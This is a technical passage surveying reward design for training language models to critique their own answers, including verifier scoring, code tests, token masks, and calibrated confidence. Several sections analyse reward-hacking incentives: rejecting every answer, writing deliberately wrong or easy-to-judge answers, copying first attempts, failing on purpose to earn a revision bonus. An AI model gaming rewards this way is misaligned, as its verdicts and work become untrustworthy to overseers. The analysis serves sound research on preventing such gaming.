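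For each new proof, the verifier generated several independent critiques. When a critique reported a fault, the model generated several meta-verifications of it, and the critique counted as valid if most of these confirmed its findings. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score were valid, the proof received that score. If no critique contained a confirmed fault, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

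In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking. The paper reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figure. The procedure protects better against invented faults than against missed ones. An invented fault has to survive a majority vote, but if every critique misses a real fault, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as sound. More critiques per proof reduce this risk, but they don't help with errors the verifier can't detect.

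In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first and used it as the starting point for the generator. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both write and judge proofs, as the final model does.

For the hardest competition problems, the researchers ran this model in a long search. The search began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of every proof. In each round, the software kept the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight critiques, favoring those that reported faults. The model then wrote a revised proof for every pair. The search ended after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks.

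According to the experts who marked the best proofs, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and part of a fifth. Both results were at gold-medal level. In the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

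The model's self-critiques were informative. Shao and colleagues had the model attempt each of a set of olympiad problems 32 times and picked the proof it scored highest. The verifier rated these proofs well above the average attempt. When the long search failed to solve a problem, the model could usually identify the real faults in its proof. But the paper includes no model trained without the critique reward, and the search used a lot of computing, so the medals can't be credited to the critique reward in particular. By April 2026 a small open model, *QED-Nano* (2026), matched or exceeded DeepSeekMath-V2 using software that organised its repeated attempts.

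### A critique that leads to a better answer

A critique can be correct but give little help in fixing the answer. "There is a mistake in step 3" is true of the solution x = −1, but "add 6 to both sides instead of subtracting it" is more helpful. One way to reward helpfulness is to have a model revise the answer using the critique, then score the revision.

An answer may improve after a critique only because the model got another try, so this score needs care. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), models revised their answers using their own critiques. Critiques that a helpfulness model rated more highly seemed to produce better revisions, though the results were noisy. But the best of eight revisions written without a critique was competitive with the critique-based revisions, and possibly better.

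In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduced the effect of luck by sampling several corrections for each critique. If $m$ out of $n$ corrections reached the right answer, the critique's reward was $m/n$. They also subtracted 1 if hand-written rules detected invented content in the critique. The first answer and the correction had separate rewards, based on the checker.

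Removing the critique reward lowered average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 78.4% to 73.2% for a 7B Qwen model and from 68.8% to 64.2% for a DeepSeek model of the same size. These effects are large, but they concern the corrected answers and provide little information about the verdicts. The sampling also takes a lot of computation, because each first answer gets four critiques and each critique gets eight corrections, for a total of 32 corrections per first answer.

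The score $m/n$ includes revisions that would have succeeded without the critique. If the model would reach the right answer in seven out of ten revisions without help, an empty critique scores 0.7. That amount is the same for every critique of a given answer, so a good baseline removes it from the advantage. But the advantage still doesn't distinguish a critique that assesses the answer from one that ignores it, solves the problem again and gives the result.

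#### Why corrections don't teach sound verdicts

Xi and colleagues tried three rewards that depended only on whether the actor's answer was right before and after the critique. Under these rewards, their critics became too cautious or too aggressive. *ReCrit* (2026) later proposed a fourth version, which treats each of the four possible transitions differently.

| Answer before and after | Final correctness | Change in correctness | Weighted correction | ReCrit |
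|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 | strong reward |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | weak reward |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | strong penalty |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | weak penalty |

The first two rewards push the critic the same way on average. The second equals the first minus the correctness of the original answer, which is fixed before the critic starts to write and so acts as a baseline. This agrees with the experiment, in which both rewards produced the cautious critics. Under the weighted version, the critic risks only 0.2 by challenging a right answer and can gain 1 by fixing a wrong one, which encourages aggressive changes. To prevent this, ReCrit strongly penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. It penalizes staying wrong only weakly, so that the model doesn't learn to change answers blindly.

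The verdict affects the reward only through what the actor does next, and better weights don't fix this problem. Suppose the critic says "step 3 is wrong" about the correct solution x = 11. The actor may redo the step and get 11 again, in which case the critic gets the full reward for a false verdict. If the critic rightly rejects x = −1 and the actor then makes another mistake, the critic gets no reward for a correct verdict. A critic trained this way can learn when to encourage changes without learning which answers are right.

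Results from two earlier methods that reward only corrections, Retroformer and CTRL, support this. On MATH, a 3B critic trained only on written examples judged 66.5% of solutions correctly, compared with 65.1% with Retroformer's correction rewards and 69.3% with CTRL's. The actor failed on 63.1% of the problems, so a critic that rejected every solution would have done nearly as well. When the verdict was also rewarded directly, all three versions judged between 82.0% and 82.8% of solutions correctly, so the choice of correction reward made little difference.

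The improvement didn't carry over well to unfamiliar problems. The researchers had their 7B critic judge a 72B model's solutions to TheoremQA, a set of questions that apply theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. Its verdicts were right 46.6% of the time, about twice the 23.0% for a critic trained only on examples. But the 72B model solved just 21.4% of the questions, so a critic that rejected every solution would have been right 78.6% of the time.

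*RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both the verdict and the correction. Its critics learned to locate the first faulty step in a solution without training labels for individual steps. So a correction reward may still improve the critic's reasons when another reward covers the verdict. The correction reward helps least when the answer is already right, because the best correction is then no change, and a sound explanation earns no more than approval without one.

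### Critiques in the form of code tests

Some critiques come with evidence that makes them easy to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim paired with a *witness*, such as a counterexample, a violated constraint or a failing test. The critique is valid if a verifier can confirm it within a fixed budget. For programs, the verifier can be a computer.

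*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) trained a model to write a program and then a set of tests, each with an input and the output that a correct program should produce. A Python interpreter runs the program on the tests, and the model uses the results to revise both the program and the tests. This repeats until the program passes or the model runs out of turns.

During training, each problem comes with a known correct solution. The reward for a set of tests is the share that this solution passes:

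$$r_{\text{ver}} = \frac{\text{tests that the known solution passes}}{\text{tests written}}.$$

If the task is to solve linear equations, a test with the input 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 and the expected output 11 is valid. The same test with an expected output of −1 is invalid because the known solution returns 11. Checking tests against the known solution detects invented faults mechanically, without a grader. On its own, this check doesn't reward tests for being demanding. A test with a trivial input and the correct output is valid, but most wrong programs will pass it.

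Jin and colleagues dealt with this by also rewarding the tests for any improvement in the next version of the program. A test that exposes a real bug can earn this extra reward, while a trivial one usually can't. The validity reward goes only to the turn in which the model wrote the tests. If the turns in which it wrote programs also received that reward, the model could gain by writing trivial programs that made the tests easier to get right. The reward for the final program still applies to every turn.

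Training on 11,151 programming problems raised the share of valid tests from about 50% to nearly 90%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, a 32B model solved 38.0% with up to six turns of writing and testing. The same model solved 33.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning, with one attempt and no interpreter. A version that started from a stronger model solved 42.4% with up to 19 turns, although it had at most three in training.

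In use, there is no known correct program to filter out bad tests, so the model has to rely on the tests it writes. A wrong expected output could then lead it to break a working program. This rarely happened. With 19 turns, 0.18% of initially correct programs ended up wrong, while 10.56% of initially wrong programs ended up correct.

Most of the benefit came from running the tests rather than from rewarding them. When Jin and colleagues kept the loop but rewarded only the final outcome, the model solved 37.5% of the problems, compared with 38.0% under the full scheme. With the separate rewards, test accuracy improved faster and more steadily, and the outputs were shorter. The small difference in problems solved makes sense because the outcome reward already encourages the model to write good tests. A test in this loop, unlike a critique of a finished answer, can change the program the model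 submits.

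## Deciding which tokens receive which reward

Once the answer and the critique each have a score, a designer can either add the scores or use a mask to keep them separate. The gradient of the summed reward shows what the mask changes.

### The gradient of a summed reward

Call the problem $x$, the answer $y$ and the critique $c$. The model writes the answer with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and then the critique with probability $\pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$. The answer's reward $R_a(y)$ depends only on the answer. The critique's reward $R_c(y,c)$ depends on both parts, because the same verdict can be true of one answer and false of another. Training on the sum maximises

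$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y,c}\big[R_a(y) + R_c(y,c)\big].$$

The log-probability of the whole output is the log-probability of the answer plus that of the critique, so the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y,c}\Big[\big(R_a(y) + R_c(y,c)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x,y)\big)\Big].$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one for each pairing of a reward with a part of the text.

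| | Effect on answer tokens | Effect on critique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer's reward | correct answers become more likely | zero on average |
| Critique's reward | answers that are easy to judge become more likely | accurate critiques become more likely |

The answer's reward is already fixed when the model starts to write the critique, so it has no effect on average on how the model learns to write critiques. It does add noise in a finite batch. Suppose the answer's advantage and the critique's advantage are independent, and each is +1 or −1 equally often. Adding them doubles the mean square of the multiplier on the critique's tokens, so the model needs roughly twice as many rollouts to learn the critique equally well. With GRPO, the average effect is also no longer exactly zero, because GRPO divides the summed reward by a standard deviation that depends partly on the critique.

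The critique's reward does have an average effect on the answer. Let $q(y)$ be the average critique reward for answer $y$. If an accurate verdict earns 1 and an inaccurate one earns 0, $q(y)$ is the probability that the model judges $y$ correctly. The term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[q(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

which is the gradient a designer would get by rewarding the answer with $q(y)$ directly.

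### What a mask removes

A mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if token $t$ of rollout $i$ belongs to the answer and 0 if it belongs to the critique. With separate advantages $A_i^a$ and $A_i^c$ for the two parts, the token's advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = m_{i,t}\,A_i^a + (1 - m_{i,t})\,A_i^c.$$

This removes both the noise from the critique's tokens and the incentive to write answers that are easy to judge. DCPO, a method covered in the next section, applies the same idea to an answer and a stated confidence.

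That incentive is not always harmful. Suppose that when a model writes out its solutions in full, 80% of them are right and 95% of its verdicts on them are accurate. When it writes in a compressed style, 85% of its solutions are right but only 75% of its verdicts are accurate. The summed reward averages 1.75 for full solutions and 1.60 for compressed ones, so it favours the full style, while a masked answer reward favours the compressed style. If people will read the solutions or another program will check them, a designer may prefer to give up five percentage points of solution accuracy for solutions that are easier to judge.

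But an answer can also be easy to judge because it is obviously wrong. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 20% of the time and judges its attempts accurately only 70% of the time because it approves too many of them. An honest attempt then earns 0.9 on average, 0.2 for the answer and 0.7 for the verdict, while a nonsensical answer followed by "this is wrong" earns 1. A mask that keeps the critique's reward from the answer's tokens removes this incentive. A designer who also wants readable solutions can then score readability separately, as part of the answer's reward.

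The masked update is no longer the gradient of the expected sum of the two rewards. As a result, the critique's accuracy can fall during training if the answers drift towards the compressed style, even when every critique update is working as intended.

Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh (2021), in *Factored Policy Gradients*, explain more generally which rewards can be left out of an action's update. They draw a line from each action to every reward it can affect. Leaving out a reward with no line from the action keeps the gradient unbiased and usually makes it less noisy, but leaving out any other reward introduces bias. One of their diagrams has the structure of an answer and a critique, with one action that affects both rewards and another that affects only the second.

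Bias can be worth accepting. Spooner and colleagues trained a controller for nine traffic lights and counted only the delays on streets next to each light. It learned faster and ultimately performed better than a controller trained on delays across the whole network. In a larger network, results got steadily worse as they counted delays on more distant streets. However, a traffic light has little influence on distant streets, while an answer strongly affects how hard its critique is to write, so accepting bias may not help a language model.

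### Four rollouts under both rewards

The next table adds the split reward to the earlier example of four attempts to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5. The answer and the critique have equal weight.

| Rollout | Result | Critique | Summed: all tokens | Split: answer tokens | Split: critique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x = 11 | "this solution is correct" | +1.41 | +1 | +1 |
| B | x = 11 | "step 3 is wrong" | 0 | +1 | −1 |
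| C | x = −1 | "this solution is correct" | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |
| D | x = −1 | "step 3 is wrong" | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Rollout D has a wrong answer and an accurate critique. Under the summed reward, every token has an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from the rollout. Under the split reward, the answer gets −1 and the critique gets +1. In rollout B, the split reward reinforces the correct answer and discourages the false complaint.

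In this group, the summed reward still favors correct answers on average. The two correct answers have a mean advantage of +0.71, and the two wrong ones have a mean of −0.71. This happens because the critique is right equally often about correct and wrong answers.

If the model rejects every solution, a correct answer earns 1 and its critique 0, while a wrong answer earns 0 and its critique 1. All four totals are 1, so every summed advantage is zero and the model stops learning to solve the equation. Separate rewards still give correct answers an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. They also discourage rejection after a correct solution and encourage it after a wrong one.

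If the model instead approves every solution, the totals are 2, 2, 0 and 0. The summed advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as the split advantages for both parts. A mask therefore changes little at the start of training if the model approves nearly everything, but it starts to matter once the model rejects some of its answers.

### Stepwise Think-Critique

The derivation assumes that the critique comes after the finished answer. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, the model critiques each step before writing the next one, so a critique can change the rest of the solution. The method therefore applies the answer's reward to every token and uses a mask to restrict the critique's reward to critique tokens.

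The researchers first taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write in this format. They sampled 10,000 solutions, had GPT-5 critique every step, and kept 5,056 well-formed examples in which the last label agreed with the checker. During reinforcement learning, the software normalised the answer, critique and format rewards separately within each group of eight rollouts. It then gave token $t$ of rollout $k$ the advantage

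$$A_{k,t} = \lambda_{\text{reason}} A^{(k)}_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_{\text{format}} A^{(k)}_{\text{format}} + \lambda_{\text{crit}}\,\alpha\, A^{(k)}_{\text{crit}}\,\mathbb{1}[t \in \text{critique}].$$

The last factor is the mask, which is 1 for critique tokens and 0 for the others. The $\lambda$ terms are weights. The factor $\alpha$ is the number of tokens in the group divided by the number of critique tokens. It corrects for the training objective averaging over all tokens, which would otherwise dilute a reward that only some of them receive. On AIME 2024 problems, the trained model wrote about 6,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,600 of critique per output, which would give an $\alpha$ of about 3.3.

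The answer's reward is a useful signal for a critique in the middle of the solution. If the model marks a faulty step as wrong and then repairs it, the correct result reinforces the useful critique. The same reward can also reinforce a false critique, for example when the model marks a sound step as wrong, repeats it and still gets the right answer. Nothing follows the last critique, so the answer's reward only adds noise to that critique's training signal.

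The critiques may have little influence on the solutions, since the trained model solved about as many problems without its critiques as with them. This weakens the case for giving critique tokens the answer's reward. But the comparison was made after training, so the critiques could still have helped the model learn.

The critique's reward also doesn't distinguish accurate comments from inaccurate ones in the same output. An AIME output had about 250 steps, each with a critique of roughly ten tokens, and all 250 critiques received the advantage of the last verdict. Training therefore makes an accurate comment on step 12 less likely if the model misjudges the final answer.

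The training schedule also kept the answer and critique rewards out of the same update, so the experiments don't show how well the mask works when both are active. For about 450 steps, the researchers set the critique weight to zero. For about another 450, they alternated between the two rewards every 40 steps to reduce conflict between them. The small format reward stayed on throughout.

### SPOC

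Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, also put answers and critiques in one output, but the model finishes a solution before judging it. If the verdict is favourable, the output ends. Otherwise the model writes and judges another solution. They call the method SPOC and describe it as a game in which the same model plays both proposer and verifier.

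To prepare the model, the researchers sampled several solutions to each problem. They then showed the original model a correct solution next to another attempt, asked it to explain any error in at most two sentences, and used these explanations as examples of verification. During fine-tuning, they masked the tokens of wrong solutions so that the model learned to respond to errors without learning to make them. They also weighted examples with correct and incorrect first solutions about equally, which made the verdicts more accurate and the later reinforcement learning more stable.

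In reinforcement learning, every message has its own reward. One version of the algorithm also gives every message its own advantage. If $r_{k,l}$ is the reward for message $l$ in rollout $k$, then

$$A_{k,l} = \frac{r_{k,l} - \mu_l}{\sigma_l},$$

where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the mean and standard deviation for the same kind of message at the same position in the other attempts and this one. A first verdict is thus compared with other first verdicts, not with solutions.

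Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of assigning the rewards. In each cell of the table, the first number is the reward for the solution and the second is the reward for the verification.

| Solution | Verification | Corr | Last | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Correct | Inaccurate | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Wrong | Accurate | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Wrong | Inaccurate | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

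"Corr" is a split reward. "Last" gives the verification nothing, and "All" rewards it whenever the solution is correct, whatever the verdict.

The argument for "Corr" rests on the *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which neither player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Under "Corr", the proposer always earns more with a correct solution and the verifier always earns more with an accurate verdict, so the only equilibrium is for both to be right. Under the other two schemes, the verifier earns the same whatever it writes, so an equilibrium can also include inaccurate verdicts.

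This shows that verification needs a reward that depends on its accuracy, but it isn't an argument for splitting the rewards. If both players received the sum of the "Corr" rewards, each would still do better by being right, and the equilibrium would be the same.

The summed and split rewards differ in effect when the verifier has to give a verdict, because it can't simply choose to be accurate. Suppose it can't tell good solutions from bad ones and rejects them all. Under the summed reward, both players get 1 whether the solution is correct or wrong, so the proposer has no reason to solve the problem. The same thing happens in the equation example, where all four advantages in the group are zero. Under the split reward, the proposer still earns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.

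The experimental evidence for "Corr" is thin. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with "Corr" solved 61.0% of the 500 problems in MATH500, compared with 59.8% for "Last" and 58.4% for "All", which are gaps of six and thirteen problems. On two smaller competition sets, "Last" and "All" each beat "Corr" once, by a single problem. The comparison also omits verdict accuracy, where the schemes should differ most.

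The equilibrium argument also did not guarantee a good verifier. After training with "Corr", a 70-billion-parameter Llama model approved all 385 of its correct first solutions on MATH500, but also 100 of its 115 wrong ones. Its verdicts were 80% accurate, compared with 77% for approving everything. The 8-billion-parameter model rejected 135 of its 205 wrong solutions and 29 of its 295 correct ones. Its verdicts were also about 80% accurate, but approving everything would have been only 59% accurate.

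Some of the gain from using a separate advantage for each message may be recovery of performance lost to a change of format. On MATH500, an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.2% of the problems with this version and 77.6% with the default algorithm, which trains only on the best of several outputs. But the same model solved about 89% before any of this training when the researchers used its original tokenizer and chat format.

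### PAG

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when credit passes between the parts of the output. Their model writes an answer, and the software then prompts it to check each step and end with a verdict. The model makes a second and final attempt only if the verdict is "wrong". Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if correct, and each verdict earns 1 if accurate. A second attempt also receives a bonus for fixing a wrong answer or a penalty for spoiling a correct one.

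In PPO, a discount factor determines how much a future reward counts towards the current token. PAG sets this factor to zero between turns, so later rewards don't affect earlier turns. The method trains the first answer only on its own correctness, the verdict only on its own accuracy, and the second answer only on its own reward.

When Jiang and colleagues let credit from later turns pass back to earlier ones, the model began to call every answer wrong. A calculation shows why this increases the reward. Suppose every attempt is correct with probability $p$ and the model can't tell which attempts are correct. The model earns an average of $p$ for the verdict "correct", which ends the exchange. For the verdict "wrong", it earns an average of $1-p$ for accuracy and gets a second attempt, which earns an average of $p$. The bonus averages zero because the second attempt is no better than the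 first, so the total is 1, which is more than $p$ unless $p$ is 1.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the first answer's own reward but let it receive credit from the verdict. The first answers became arbitrary, the model called almost all of them wrong, and the second answers improved normally. The only incentive for the first answer was to make it easy to judge. A reward for the first answer would oppose this incentive, so the effect should be weaker with an ordinary summed reward, but the experiment shows that a model can learn in training to write answers that are easy to judge.

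Rewarding only the last turn caused the opposite failure. The model learned to approve every answer, and training improved only its first attempts. All three experiments used small models on mathematics, but they show that the answer and the critique each need their own reward, and that it matters which tokens receive each reward.

With the full method, the verdicts were informative. On MATH500, the 1.5B model solved 62.2% of the problems at the first attempt, and 81.7% of its verdicts were accurate. It approved 91.2% of its correct answers and rejected 65.8% of its wrong ones. The 7B model solved 80.3%, and 90.7% of its verdicts were accurate. Both models judged more accurately, by over ten percentage points, than they would have by approving every answer.

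### Revisions that repeat the first attempt

Rewarding a model's second attempt for being correct doesn't prevent the model from repeating its first. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced SCoRe, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model solve a problem, told it that there might be an error, and asked for a revised solution. They rewarded only the second solution. Both attempts became more accurate during training, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model learned to submit nearly the same answer twice.

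The model can earn this reward by learning to fix its mistakes, or by learning to get the first answer right and copy it. Both can score equally well on the training problems, and copying is easier to learn. Only the ability to fix mistakes helps when the first answer to a new problem is wrong.

SCoRe discourages copying in two stages. In the first, it rewards the second attempt and uses a strong penalty to keep the first attempt close to the original model's. The model then can't earn more by improving its first answer. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also gets the bonus

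$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two attempts. PAG's bonus has the same form. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

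Training on two attempts clearly matters. It is less certain how much the first stage and the bonus each contribute, because the bonus, for example, accounts for only nine more problems solved at the second attempt.

The effect of the bonus depends on which tokens receive it. If only the second attempt's tokens do, the bonus's $-\alpha r_1$ term is a baseline, so the bonus multiplies the second attempt's reward by $1+\alpha$ and adds no new incentive. If the first attempt's tokens also receive it, the bonus can reward failing the first attempt on purpose. With $\alpha = 2$, two correct answers earn 2 in total, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 3. Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1, so a designer who copies this bonus should not apply it to the first attempt's tokens.

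To keep the model from copying its first answer, PAG asks for a revision only when the model has judged that answer wrong. If that judgment is correct, copying the answer earns no reward. When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise every time, it soon went back to repeating its first answer.

The resulting gain in answer accuracy is modest. On MATH500, the 1.5B model's final accuracy was 65.2% with PAG, 63.9% with the researchers' own version of SCoRe, 64.0% with plain training on two attempts and 64.5% with plain training on three. PAG's main advantages over SCoRe are that it needs only one stage of training and produces a usable verdict.

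### Finding the boundaries

To apply a mask, the software must identify where the answer ends. The most dependable way to do this is to end the answer and request the critique in a new turn, as PAG does, or in a new prompt, as RISE does. The software then sets the boundary, so the model can't move it.

When the model writes the answer and critique in one pass, it has to mark the boundary between them itself. SPOC ends each message with a special token. *Stepwise Think-Critique* splits the reasoning at blank lines and encloses each critique and its score in tags. If the model opens a critique tag too early, part of its solution gets the critique's reward. If it doesn't close the tag, the next reasoning step may get that reward.

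If the model writes no critique, the critique reward is zero, but a strict mask leaves no critique tokens to receive the resulting negative advantage. The model can therefore skip the critique without penalty. A separate format reward on all tokens solves this, which is a good reason for *Stepwise Think-Critique* to apply its format reward to the whole output. Dropping malformed outputs from training would not solve it, and a model could still skip the critique on the problems that are hardest for it to judge.

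Broken formats also distort the results. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, the software could read a final verdict in only 53.6% of outputs after fine-tuning and 77.8% after reinforcement learning. Most failures came from outputs that ran too long or had unmatched score tags. The reported verdict accuracy excludes these unreadable outputs, which made up more than a fifth of the total even after reinforcement learning.

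PAG's comparison has the opposite problem. Before training, the 1.5B model approved 52.9% of its correct answers and rejected 4.4% of its wrong ones. The SCoRe version approved 14.3% and rejected 0.4%. If the SCoRe version had always given a readable verdict, it could have scored this low on both only by being wrong far more often than chance. Most of its outputs therefore probably lacked the required closing sentence, and much of PAG's 50-point gain in verdict accuracy may come from learning to write that sentence. The comparison with a baseline that approves every answer is fairer.

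#### Boundaries inside free-form reasoning

Reasoning models often check their work without marking where a check begins. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) finds boundaries in such text by searching for signs of an intermediate answer, such as a boxed result or the phrase "the answer is". Its method, DASH, compares each intermediate answer with the known solution and uses the comparison to score the text that led to that answer.

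Suppose a model solves the equation, writes x = 11, reconsiders and ends with x = −1. GRPO gives the whole output a negative advantage, including the correct solution at the start. DASH gives the text before x = 11 a weak positive advantage and the reconsideration a negative one. If the model then returned to x = 11, that last segment would get a positive advantage. The rules are as follows:

- A segment that ends in a correct answer gets a positive advantage, which shrinks each time the model merely confirms the same result.
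- A segment that ends in a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, which grows towards the end of the segment.
- Text before the first intermediate answer gets the usual advantage if the final answer is correct. If the model found the correct answer and lost it, this text gets a weak positive advantage. If the model never found it, the text gets none.

DASH also changes the reward for the whole output. A model that reaches the correct answer and then abandons it gets a higher reward than one that never reaches it, and the extra reward is larger if the model abandons the answer late.

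DASH raised a 4B model's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 56.95% to 57.48% with GRPO, and from 58.13% to 59.45% with a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. On two other models, the gains with GRPO were 1.5 and 4.1 points.

However, these gains don't come from the segment scores alone. When Lee and colleagues kept the scores but removed the partial reward for abandoned answers, accuracy fell to 54.6%, below plain GRPO. One likely reason is that DASH scales each segment's score by the size of the rollout's ordinary advantage. Without the partial reward, that advantage is zero when every final answer in a group is wrong, so the model learns nothing from the segments. The method also works only where software can recognise and check an intermediate answer, so it suits mathematics better than open-ended writing.

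### Shared parameters

A mask selects the tokens that contribute to an update, but it doesn't separate the parameters that the answer and the critique share. If a critique $c$ has advantage $A^c$ and the training step has size $\eta$, the log-probability of an answer $y'$ to some problem $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\, A^c\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x,y) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x').$$

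The dot product measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. Unless it is zero, training the critique makes that answer more or less likely, even though none of the answer's tokens received the critique's reward.

Jiang and colleagues observed this effect when they trained a model only on verdicts. Its first answers improved too, although less than with the full method. This agrees with the results of Chen and colleagues described earlier. Judging a solution requires much of the same mathematics as writing one, so it is plausible that training on one would help the other. But the effect can also be harmful, and the alternating schedule in *Stepwise Think-Critique* was a precaution against that.

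Using a separate critic model avoids the problem. Within one model, a designer can penalise changes to the answers while training the critique, much as SCoRe does for the first attempt during its first stage. But the penalty can grow out of control during training and drive the reward to zero, as it did in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025). In that paper, a model first fine-tuned on examples of correction didn't collapse, even with a large penalty. The researchers suspect that the other small models failed because they weren't good enough at correcting themselves at the start.

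## Measured effects of separating the rewards: answers with stated confidence

The shortest possible critique is the model's stated probability that its answer is right. Researchers have compared separate and summed rewards more directly for this probability than for written critiques, because it can be scored using only a checker's result on the answer.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

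A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The software sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

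where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The *Brier score* is the average of $(q-a)^2$ over all answers, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

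Suppose three models each solve six of ten equations.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five answers (four right), 0.4 for the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The second model has no calibration error, but its confidence does not help anyone decide which answers to trust. For this reason, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report AUROC alongside ECE in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

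The Brier score also works as a penalty in training. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, stating a confidence of $q$ gives an average penalty of $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest when $q = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.40 for stating 1, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.24 for stating 0.6. Under the absolute-error reward in DeepSeekMath-V2, stating 1 gave the highest average reward in the same situation.

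### RLCR: one summed reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier penalty to the usual reward for a correct answer. In their method, RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence. Every token then gets its advantage from the total

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability, which earns $p^2$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 avoids the penalty but earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the honest policy is best for the Brier score and extend the result to other bounded proper scores. The result doesn't hold for the logarithmic score, which is proper but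 unbounded. With natural logarithms, an answer with a 20% chance of being right and an honest confidence earns −0.30 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

This guarantee applies to the best possible policy, and a model in training may be far from it. If the model states a confidence more than twice its real chance of being right, its average reward is negative, and it would earn more by failing deliberately and stating a confidence of 0. But an overconfident model rarely states a confidence of 0, so training has few chances to reinforce that behaviour.

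The summed reward reduced calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages, and sometimes removed one or both passages. Compared with rewarding only the answer, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. In mathematics, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.7%.

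### DCPO: separate rewards and a mask

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a summed reward sacrifices accuracy for calibration. In their method, DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker and a confidence. The answer's tokens get an advantage based only on correctness. The confidence's tokens get one based on

$$R_c = -\left|\,q - \left(\tfrac12 m + \tfrac12 a\right)\right|,$$

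where $m$ is the share of the group's answers that are right. If two of four attempts at an equation succeed, the target is 0.75 after a right answer and 0.25 after a wrong one. The group's success rate makes the target steadier, and the answer's own result lets the model learn to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

The absolute error in this reward is not a proper score. Suppose 60% of a large group's answers are right and the model can't tell which. The targets are then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating 0.8 gives an average error of 0.20, while stating the true accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.24, so the reward favours some overconfidence. The paper's theorem that confidence will match accuracy assumes a proper score, so it doesn't apply to the method's reward.

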